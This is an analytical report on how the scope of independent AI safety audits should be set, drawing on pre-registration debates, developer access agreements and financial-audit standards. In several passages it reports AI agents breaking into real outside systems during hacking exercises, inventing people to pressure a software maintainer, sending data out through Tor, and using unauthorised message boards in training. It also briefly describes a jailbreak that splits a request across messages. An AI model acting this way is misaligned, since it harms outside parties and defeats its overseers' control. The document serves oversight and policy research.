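Developers' own safety policies are a natural starting point for an audit's scope, but they contain little about unexpected risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because the policies concentrate on set categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. An audit scope based on such a policy will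 have the same gap.

The incidents of July 2026 illustrate the danger. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks, on which AI agents practise hacking, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the human maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had designed the exercise to measure hacking skill, so the scores would not have revealed the deception.

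Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The company acknowledged that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". It had never tried an exercise that contained conflicting cues about whether the internet was real and had no solution within the rules.

But Anthropic didn't regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. It had already described milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models. Both behaviours could therefore have been on a registered list, but the list would have lacked the situation that brought out their severe form. This strengthens the case for letting testers change the settings as they go, although it weakens the claim that nobody can list the behaviours that matter.

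OpenAI has accepted some of this freedom. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent lab work as "open-ended testing", in which outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability. But OpenAI also reviews and approves what the teams publish, so readers may get neither a plan nor the full evidence, and Cotra's case for doing without a list of tests depends on getting that evidence.

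### What a plan can't repair

Some critics object to pre-registration even for ordinary research. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues argued that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that it matches the underlying theory. Where the match is poor, better statistics do little good, and they saw little reason to expect that registering a plan would lead to a better theory. For example, an auditor might count a model's false statements in 200 runs and call the result a deception rate. If most of those statements are honest mistakes, the auditor has measured the wrong thing, and registering the pass mark doesn't help. Amazon made a similar objection when it complained that researchers had tested the wrong function.

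Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) showed in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* that a test can be valid even if the analyst designed it after seeing the data, provided the calculation allows for that. Suppose an auditor compares how often two models lie, notices that model A lied more, and only then tests whether A is worse. The usual 5% cutoff now gives a 10% chance of a false alarm, because the auditor would have tested B in the same way if B had looked worse. Halving the cutoff to 2.5% restores the 5% rate. A team that registers a plan with the wrong statistical assumptions and follows it exactly can still get more false alarms than it expects, in which case registration adds only a "superficial veneer of rigor".

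Devezer and colleagues are right about the statistics, but an outsider can't halve the cutoff to correct for an early look at the data that the auditor never mentioned. Lakens (2024), in *New paper*, defends pre-registration on the narrower ground that it lets others judge how severe a test was, meaning roughly how likely it was to expose a false claim. In a dispute about selectivity, that is most of what readers want to know. Devezer and colleagues also grant that registration helps with documentation and transparent reporting.

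Their worry about exploration applies more directly to audits. They reject the idea that exploratory research is where sloppy statistics belong, and think this description "severely handicaps the process of discovery". Good exploration, in their view, requires knowledge of the subject, rich data, robust methods and an honest record. If an auditor puts every unexpected finding in an appendix marked "exploratory", readers may learn to skip it.

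Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation must come before the data that test it. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers wrote that if data suggest an explanation, the same data can't give it a fair test. Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, replied that existing observations can rigorously test an explanation proposed afterwards, as long as it has implications beyond what it was meant to explain. They want researchers to be open about what they observed, but consider it irrelevant when they observed it.

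Anthropic's second look at its incidents shows how following the evidence can work. In July it had said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to take it for a real system, which would be surprising if the output itself pointed to a simulation. Anthropic also re-ran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Wagenmakers could accept this too, since much of the evidence came from new runs.

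### A security flaw in a deception audit

The standard reply to the critics is that registration labels unplanned work but doesn't forbid it. Nosek, Beck and colleagues added in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* that researchers need good judgment and humility to report both what they planned and what happened.

Suppose an auditor registers a deception audit of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. The auditor plans to give the agent 400 impossible tasks and count how often it pretends to have finished. While reading the transcripts, a tester notices that the agent opened another customer's files in three runs. The barrier that should confine it to one folder has a flaw.

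Once a colleague has reproduced the security hole on a fresh test installation, the auditor can report it without qualification, even if the audit was about deception and the testers looked at many other things. Corrections for multiple tests address results that could arise by chance, and a break-in that works every time someone repeats it is not a chance result. The auditor should tell the developer first and allow time for a repair. AISI likewise notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing.

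The count of three runs deserves much less weight. Three in 400 is 0.75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.2%, but that range applies only to impossible tasks. An agent that has no honest way to finish a task may be more likely to look for a dishonest one. This was also only one of dozens of oddities the testers could have noticed. The auditor should report the count as a lead and register a new test, perhaps of 400 ordinary tasks, that defines a forbidden file. If the true rate on ordinary tasks were also 0.75%, the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5%, so finding none would be evidence that the rate is lower.

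AISI also unexpectedly found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. It reported the counts but wrote that it couldn't yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Anthropic has since built planned tests from its own incidents. In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did such things about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

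The developer in the invented case can fairly object if the auditor left out the test conditions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a similar point about AISI's agents in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The developer can also dispute how serious the security hole is, since specialists in deception may misjudge that, and can object to a headline that calls its security poor, because nobody tested its security as a whole. If the testers looked for other problems only after the deception tests found nothing, the developer can ask them to say so. But it can't fairly object that security was outside the registered scope. A developer that could suppress findings on that ground would have every reason to negotiate a narrow scope and so steer what the auditor could report.

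### Reporting a surprise and pursuing it

Labels determine what the auditor may report, but not how far the auditor may investigate it. The tester who finds the security hole will want to know whose files it exposes and whether the agent has used it before. Finding out could require opening real customers' data or searching months of records, and the developer agreed to neither.

METR's investigation at OpenAI was limited to an agreed period that ended on 13 July. The agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date, and agents in training had used unauthorised message boards since May. METR could mention both facts but could not investigate them or examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. Its later, looser agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and runs for eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agree.

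A registration could leave similar room by reserving, say, a third of the auditor's time and access for following leads. Supporters of registration can easily accept that. Cotra's argument suggests that a third is too little where the science is this young, and that the rest of the plan should consist of questions, as METR's did. But with only questions, readers don't know how many tests were planned, which they need to know to interpret a single alarming result. For a well-understood measure, such as an error rate across groups, that loss outweighs the added freedom, and the auditor should register the tests. For the risk that a model escapes human control, readers would learn little from knowing that 60 tests were planned if the tests themselves were guesses, so broad questions with a published log of every search look better.

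## The case for limits set by the developer

An auditor who follows a lead through a developer's systems may come across plans for an unannounced model, a customer's files, or a working method for getting past a safeguard. Developers therefore argue that they need a say in where auditors look and what they publish. Developers also know their systems best, so their advice can save an auditor time. Several of the limits they want are easy to defend, and most of those would work just as well if the developer published them before testing began.

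### What developers want to protect

Anthropic explained its position in October 2026, when it opened its offices to staff from METR. Some information relevant to its safety work "could be useful to malicious actors", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

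Limits on dangerous detail are the easiest to justify. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, but complies if the user spreads the request over four messages. The public needs to know that the safeguard failed, and how often. Hardly anyone outside the developer needs the four messages themselves, which an attacker could use until the safeguard was fixed.

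The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that OpenAI helped to found, sets out the industry's general position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and for model weights, the learned numbers that anyone could use to run a copy of the model. It also wants assessors to show that they can keep secrets before they receive any. This seems fair, because developers sometimes lend testers a version with fewer safeguards, and anyone who stole it would have a more dangerous product than any customer can buy.

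But somebody has to decide what is necessary. An auditor can list the files it needs to repeat a published test but not those it needs to look for unknown problems, as METR found with its Frontier Risk Report. Limiting access to a strict minimum therefore favours audits of things the developer already knows about.

Staff time is a more ordinary constraint. To repeat a developer's test, an outsider needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, and the company's staff have to assemble them. Some tests also require resources that most outsiders lack. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether criminals could retrain it to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outside experts to review the methods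 and results. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

That was a sensible way to narrow an audit, and the published reasons for rejecting advice are a good precedent. But the Forum acknowledges that reviewing methods can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran a test.

Developers also want to see a report before the public does, so that they have time to fix flaws attackers could use and to correct errors, such as METR's early misreading of an agent's name. They don't need the power to stop publication for either purpose.

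### Advice on where to look

The Forum says that few experts can both draw out a model's abilities and judge the danger in a specialist field. It suggests that these experts concentrate repeat tests on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. The developer usually knows which results those are.

An invented example shows roughly how much such advice helps. An auditor has twelve weeks to cover four risk domains. The cyberattack domain has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw and the other three have a 10% chance each, but only the developer knows this. If a domain has a flaw, each week spent on it has a one-in-five chance of exposing it. Over 100 such audits, an auditor who spends three weeks on each domain would find about 39 of the roughly 80 flaws.

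If the developer honestly recommends cyberattacks, the auditor can spend nine weeks there and one on each of the other domains, and will find about 49 flaws. If the developer dishonestly steers the auditor into spending nine weeks on one of the safer domains and only one on cyberattacks, the auditor will find about 23. Compared with ignoring the advice, following it finds ten more flaws if the developer is honest and 16 fewer if not. On these figures, the auditor should follow the advice only if it is at least 62% confident that the developer is being honest.

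Publishing the developer's advice should make the developer more likely to give it honestly. If someone discovered a cyberattack flaw a year later, anyone could see that the developer had told the auditor to look elsewhere.

The Forum also suggests giving people who attack a model's safeguards a list of known weaknesses, so that they don't waste effort finding them again. That's reasonable, but an audit report that covers only new weaknesses will make the product look safer than it is. The report should at least include the number of weaknesses already on the list.

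### Who proposes the scope and who settles disputes

In the Forum's account, developers choose the purpose, timing and depth of outside work. They may ask an assessor to confirm their own tests, to test the model by independent methods, or to supply expertise they lack. The assessor picks the methods when the testing is open-ended. The Forum describes its members' practices rather than setting rules, and it gives no procedure for disputes. It concedes that attacks on safeguards can expose weaknesses that "prescribed testing based on a priori agreement might miss". This admission is useful because it comes from developers, and it counts against narrow limits as much as against rigid test plans.

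OpenAI's contracts were restrictive at that time. Extracts the company published in November 2025 defined confidential information to include unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. If such a contract set the scope, the assessor would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish that scope.

In May 2026 the company issued OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which is mainly about designing valid tests. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the playbook covers five things that assessments increasingly need to disclose:

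- the system the assessor tested
- its access to tools and the harness, the software that runs it through the test
- the methods for drawing out its abilities
- the resources available
- the checks on the results

These would fill several fields of a registered scope, but none concerns who proposed the scope, who could change it or who would settle disputes about it.

OpenAI was more specific about subjects in September, when it published four priority areas and seven principles for assessors, which the journalist Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One priority is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately. It consists of specific claims that evidence can test. For instance, OpenAI might claim that, under stated conditions, its monitors catch 95% of an agent's attempts to leave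 a test environment. Assessors would examine the evidence, check whether staff had kept to those conditions, and ask whether training rewards deception. Another priority is the safeguards, which assessors would attack with partial knowledge of how they work.

Under these priorities, OpenAI proposes the subjects and several assessors divide them by expertise. Developers get time before publication to fix the problems found. They may also request redactions, but a right to request them doesn't settle what happens if the assessor refuses.

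Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, also wants to build audits around developers' claims. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such audits "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Basing the scope on claims makes it harder to shrink, because a developer can't easily narrow a claim after publishing it. However, it also gives the developer a less obvious form of control, because an auditor can't falsify a claim that the company has chosen not to make. Cotra's complaint that companies' claims are too vague to test applies here too.

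The embedded assessments introduced rules for changing a scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, has protocols for scoping, dispute resolution, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors' own announcements explain more clearly how these work. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, an assessor can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The programme's best feature is that Transluce will publish what amounts to an access log, covering what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

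OpenAI also approves the assessor's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The conflict rules include cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an auditor and the company it audits. Bak-Coleman had criticised an earlier standard for overlooking pending job offers, and a cooling-off period is the usual remedy. But a developer that approves an auditor's staff could also exclude people likely to cause it difficulty, so the access log should record any refusal and the reasons for it.

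Assessors face tighter limits on publishing what employees tell them. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such conditions publicly as essential to the pilot. That right makes the arrangement much better than one whose terms are confidential.

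Anthropic's terms for METR are looser. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Readers therefore can't assume that every audit of Anthropic described as independent took place on METR's terms.

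| Rules | Who proposes the scope | Who can change it | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | The developer, though assessors choose the methods in open-ended tests | The developer, through its control of timing and depth | No procedure |
| Anthropic, October 2026, for METR | METR, within a broad brief on safety practices, incidents and alignment | Anthropic, since it grants the access voluntarily | Anthropic for the redactions it can require; METR for its conclusions |
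| OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI and the assessor; OpenAI selects the models or training run | The assessor can ask; OpenAI decides | A contact at OpenAI, then executives and a committee of its parent foundation's board |

On paper, OpenAI's right to request redactions is weaker than Anthropic's right to require them. Transluce still lists it as a restriction on its editorial control and expects that it could keep evidence out of the report. According to Transluce, the disputes committee is independent of OpenAI's management and will receive the unredacted findings. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so it may not do much to reassure someone who suspects steering.

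### The pledge of employee-like access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the company would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same on 12 September. When OpenAI announced its pilot two months later, several safety researchers thought it fell well short of that promise.

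In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access". As far as she could tell, only two of the four could really talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors have a list of approved employees and must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx said that outsiders need to interview employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

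Tomek Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak in October, so he has a quarrel with the company, but he had been its technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job.

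Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was kinder about the programme. He thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work that nobody was forcing it to commission, but he was clear that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies had promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but took OpenAI's failure to mention Altman's stronger promise as a sign of retreat.

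OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. These are reasonable defences of the pilot as a first step, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept the pledge. Transluce, one of the four assessors, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

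The pledge was also badly worded. Ordinary employees can talk to their colleagues, but many probably can't open the company's most sensitive files, so each side can pick the kind of employee that suits its argument. A list of systems, people and records would have been much easier to check.

The pilot's terms are already causing the same trouble. OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected" models and "relevant" training data. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing. An outsider can't tell who is right, because "selected" and "relevant" don't specify which models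 or data are included.

### Limits that a developer could publish first

A developer can describe most limits by category without revealing a secret. Anthropic did so when it named training details and computing power as commercially sensitive, since nobody could work out either of them from that description. Before an audit of a chatbot, a developer could publish limits like these:

- The report will omit working instructions for weapons and any prompt that still defeats a safeguard.
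- The report will omit the sources of training data and the amount of computing power.
- The auditor may read customers' conversations only after the developer has removed names and contact details.
- The developer's engineers will give the auditor up to 60 hours of their time.
- The developer has 45 days to repair a flaw, after which the auditor may describe it.

Each of these is precise enough for an outsider to apply. For example, a competent outsider could usually tell whether a disputed passage was a working weapon recipe. "Non-public information", a ground for redaction in Transluce's agreement, is too broad because it covers nearly everything an embedded auditor sees. The category needs to be narrow enough to rule out some of the redactions the developer wants.

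A clearly stated limit can still be a bad one. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish the results for such models. A deception rate could give some hint of how capable an unannounced product is, which OpenAI may fear revealing. But OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards while still in training, so some of the most important behaviour occurs before a product exists. Delaying the results until the model's release, or for a year if OpenAI never releases it, would protect the secret while withholding much less from the public.

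Some limits can't be published in advance. If a developer announces that auditors may not ask about its next model's long-term memory, it reveals that the model will have that feature. Similarly, a developer might reasonably ask testers to postpone testing requests in Welsh until the last week because it knows that its filter fails in Welsh and is working on a fix, but publishing that limit would tell attackers which language to use. No one can list in advance the secrets that an auditor will stumble on, so the parties can agree only on the categories and on who will decide doubtful cases.

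For the memory and the Welsh filter, the developer could deposit the exact limit with a third party before testing and publish only its category, its date and the date it will become public. The published entry for the Welsh filter might read "one temporary restriction, for an unrepaired security flaw, to be published by 1 March". If the repair took longer, the developer would have to ask for an extension, and the request would go on record. The third party, which should be outside the company, could read the sealed text and confirm that the restriction fits its published category without revealing which language the filter can't handle.

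## The case for scope set by law or professional standards

Even if a third party checks a developer's sealed limits, the developer still chose them and could have refused the audit altogether. Some critics think this compromises the negotiation from the start, because a company under audit shouldn't have any say in what the auditor examines. They want the scope set by statute or by professional rules that neither side can negotiate away.

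### The objection to any negotiated scope

Dario Amodei promised evaluators such as METR employee-like access to Anthropic, and cited as a precedent the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied soon afterwards, in September 2026, that those supervisors work for the government and can send bankers to prison, whereas Anthropic can throw METR out whenever it likes.

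Gyges also doubted METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges traced $10 million of METR's recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR had told the press that it employed about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands.

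Parts of Gyges's argument are weak. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof, and calling Amodei's comparison a "malicious lie" goes well beyond the evidence. The complaint about authority is much stronger, because it holds even if everyone involved is honest. Even incorruptible staff at METR would have to consider whether pressing for one refused file would lose them access to all the others. A developer that can refuse access can also limit what an inquiry covers. METR and its partner Redwood Research disclosed that OpenAI set the period that the Hugging Face investigation could cover.

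Hiring a different evaluator might not help much. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that most of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members have financial and staff ties to the AI industry and to the charities around it. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Another of his examples, a METR board member who had advised Transluce, shows only that evaluators know one another. Former employees also know where a company's problems are likely to be, so a ban on hiring them would leave evaluators with less of that knowledge.

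Anthropic said in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic wrote these criteria and decides who meets them. A week later, the law professor Evelyn Aswad questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest can't negotiate access to the records of an incident it has never heard of, so somebody needs a standing right to look for incidents. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out in Fortune that the public knew about that summer's hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and argued that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’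 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### How financial auditors handle a refusal

Financial auditors have an awkward relationship with their clients too, because the clients usually pay them. The profession deals with this partly by restricting what clients can negotiate. In many countries, auditors follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), set by an international board.

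Under ISA 210, the client and the auditor sign an engagement letter that sets out the audit's objective and scope and what each side is responsible for. Management must agree to provide all information relevant to the accounts and unrestricted access to any staff the auditor wants to question. The auditor then decides what to test. If management proposes a restriction so severe that the auditor expects to be unable to give an opinion, the auditor must not accept the job as an audit unless the law requires it.

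If the restriction appears only after work has begun, ISA 705 applies. The auditor asks management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor informs the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If there is none, the auditor has to judge how much the gap could matter:

- If the possible errors are material (large enough to influence people who rely on the accounts) but confined to one part, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. It states that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of whatever the auditor couldn't check.
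- If the possible errors are both material and pervasive, meaning that they could run through the accounts or affect a very large part of them, the auditor resigns where the law allows. Otherwise the auditor issues a disclaimer, a report that gives no opinion and explains why.

A client can't easily switch to a weaker form of review once a financial audit has begun. Under ISA 210, the auditor can agree to the change only if there is a reasonable justification, and wanting to avoid a qualified opinion doesn't count as one.

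Clients who want less than an audit can ask for it openly at the start. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, which has a separate standard, ISRS 4400, the accountant carries out a list of exact checks. For example, the client might ask the accountant to compare 50 invoices with delivery records, and the accountant would report that 47 matched and three didn't. The report gives no opinion or assurance, so readers draw their own conclusions. The client must acknowledge that the checks suit their purpose, and the checks must be described precisely enough that a second accountant would get equivalent results.

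### One refused model

The hypothetical audit consisted of 60 tests covering four models in three risk domains. If the developer refused all access to the model that is not yet on sale, the auditor could not run 15 of the tests.

An auditor who followed ISA 705 would ask the developer to reconsider and then write to its board. Next, the auditor would look for substitutes, such as an earlier version of the model or the developer's own test logs, though the logs would help only if the auditor could check that they were complete. If there were no substitutes, the result would depend on the question the audit was meant to answer. An audit of the three models on sale could still reach a clean opinion about them. If the question was whether the developer's models as a group were acceptable, the auditor would have to at least qualify the opinion, and might have to disclaim it, because the newest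 model may carry most of the risk even though it accounts for only a quarter of the tests. But the invented audit was meant to decide whether the unreleased model should go on sale, and the auditor could give no opinion on that.

Under ISRS 4400, the two sides could agree a list of 45 tests, and the report could give 45 results without mentioning the fourth model. An AI version of the standard would therefore need a rule requiring refused tests to stay on the list.

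A report that only lists checks and results does have the big advantage of giving a press office very little to quote. HireVue could not have taken the phrase "work as advertised" from such a report.

Agreed-upon procedures also fit the present state of AI testing better than audit opinions do. An accountant's opinion is meaningful because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as a fair set of accounts. There are no comparable rules for whether a model is safe enough, so an evaluator who gave a "qualified opinion" on safety would have no defined standard to base it on. Until someone writes those criteria, most AI evaluations should probably be labelled as procedures and findings. The duty to report a refusal can be copied now, because it doesn't depend on criteria for safety. Transluce's promise to publish what OpenAI declined is a voluntary version of this duty.

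Financial auditing is an imperfect model. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while also earning large consulting fees from the company. Good rules about scope were not enough without somebody to check that auditors followed them. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress put a committee of each listed company's board in charge of hiring the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

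### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to write such rules for AI. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about the company that makes it. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business if audits became compulsory.

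A developer has many models at any time, including research versions, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship may accurately describe the best-behaved system but miss problems in the others, a failure known as "portfolio blindness".

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies.

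| Level | What the audit covers | Access | Independence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks | Several versions through the developer's interface, with some safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Standard disclosure of conflicts | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices, for months | Partial access to the models' inner workings; safety documents; interviews across departments | Cooling-off periods; several sources of income; disclosed terms | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
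| AAL-3, high | In principle everything the company does, for years | Full access to models, training data and decisions | Payment from someone other than the company; an oversight body that reads unredacted reports | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything, including the computing hardware, continuously | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

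The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for a dispute about scope. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and can catch a company that has published only its favourable results, but still has to assume that the sampled areas are representative. At AAL-3, everything is in scope and the auditor has "the authority to examine any area of concern", so a developer that withheld its unreleased model would not have had an AAL-3 audit.

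No company has had such an audit. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, given heavy investment. METR's work at Anthropic and the pilot at OpenAI resemble AAL-2 in some respects, such as access to staff, but both developers still decide what access to grant. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the cost would be small for a company of Anthropic's size. Rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

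The levels don't require developers to commission the better audit, so a developer could commission an AAL-1 audit of its safest product every year and describe it accurately. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government purchasers will demand more, and they want an inspector of AI auditors modelled on the American accounting board. They also propose independent mediation of disputes over access, and standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would follow a standard process rather than a rigid list of tests, and they could still choose their methods and "adjust scope as issues emerge", which is partly in line with Cotra's position.

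Internal auditors, who examine a company on behalf of its board, already have a routine for choosing what to audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how they study the organisation, assess its risks and list everything they could audit. The chief audit executive then proposes a plan based on those risks, and the board approves it. The managers under review don't choose the subject. A regulator could approve an external auditor's plan in much the same way. The regulator would be a better choice than the board, which is part of the company and may care as much as the managers do about a product launch.

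### What the law fixes

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The Act regulates online services, so it covers AI only where such a service uses it. The audit must cover the Act's whole chapter on companies' duties and any commitments the company has made under codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises, answer questions and not interfere. If the auditor couldn't examine something, the report must explain why, much as under ISA 705.

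Article 37 also bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, and from selling the company related services in the year before or after the audit. But the company still picks its auditor. The law also specifies what an audit must cover more firmly than how auditors must test it. For example, platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the systemic risks they identify, but somebody still has to decide what that means for a particular recommendation algorithm, and the auditor and the company can disagree about it.

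Illinois applied the idea directly to frontier AI with SB 315, a law signed in July 2026. It is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law partly answers Gyges's complaint about authority, because a covered developer can't cancel the audit when it dislikes the auditor. Whether it also answers the complaint about scope will depend on what auditors measure a developer against. If they use the developer's own safety policy, the developer will have written most of the scope itself, including the gap on unknown risks that Stelling and colleagues found in such policies.

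New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes the calculation that auditors must use. Employers must have their hiring tools audited for bias every year and publish a summary. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of them, the auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.70.

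An employer can't steer an auditor away from a calculation that Local Law 144 requires. But the calculation leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't show whether the tool can pick good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to the perfect score of 1. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

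### Missing audits in New York

Low compliance seems to be a worse problem than a narrow metric. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The employers without a published audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does that. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that hasn't published an audit uses no such tool, has concluded that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

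Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance with the law. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The low number of audits is therefore partly due to weak enforcement, and not entirely to how the law defines its scope.

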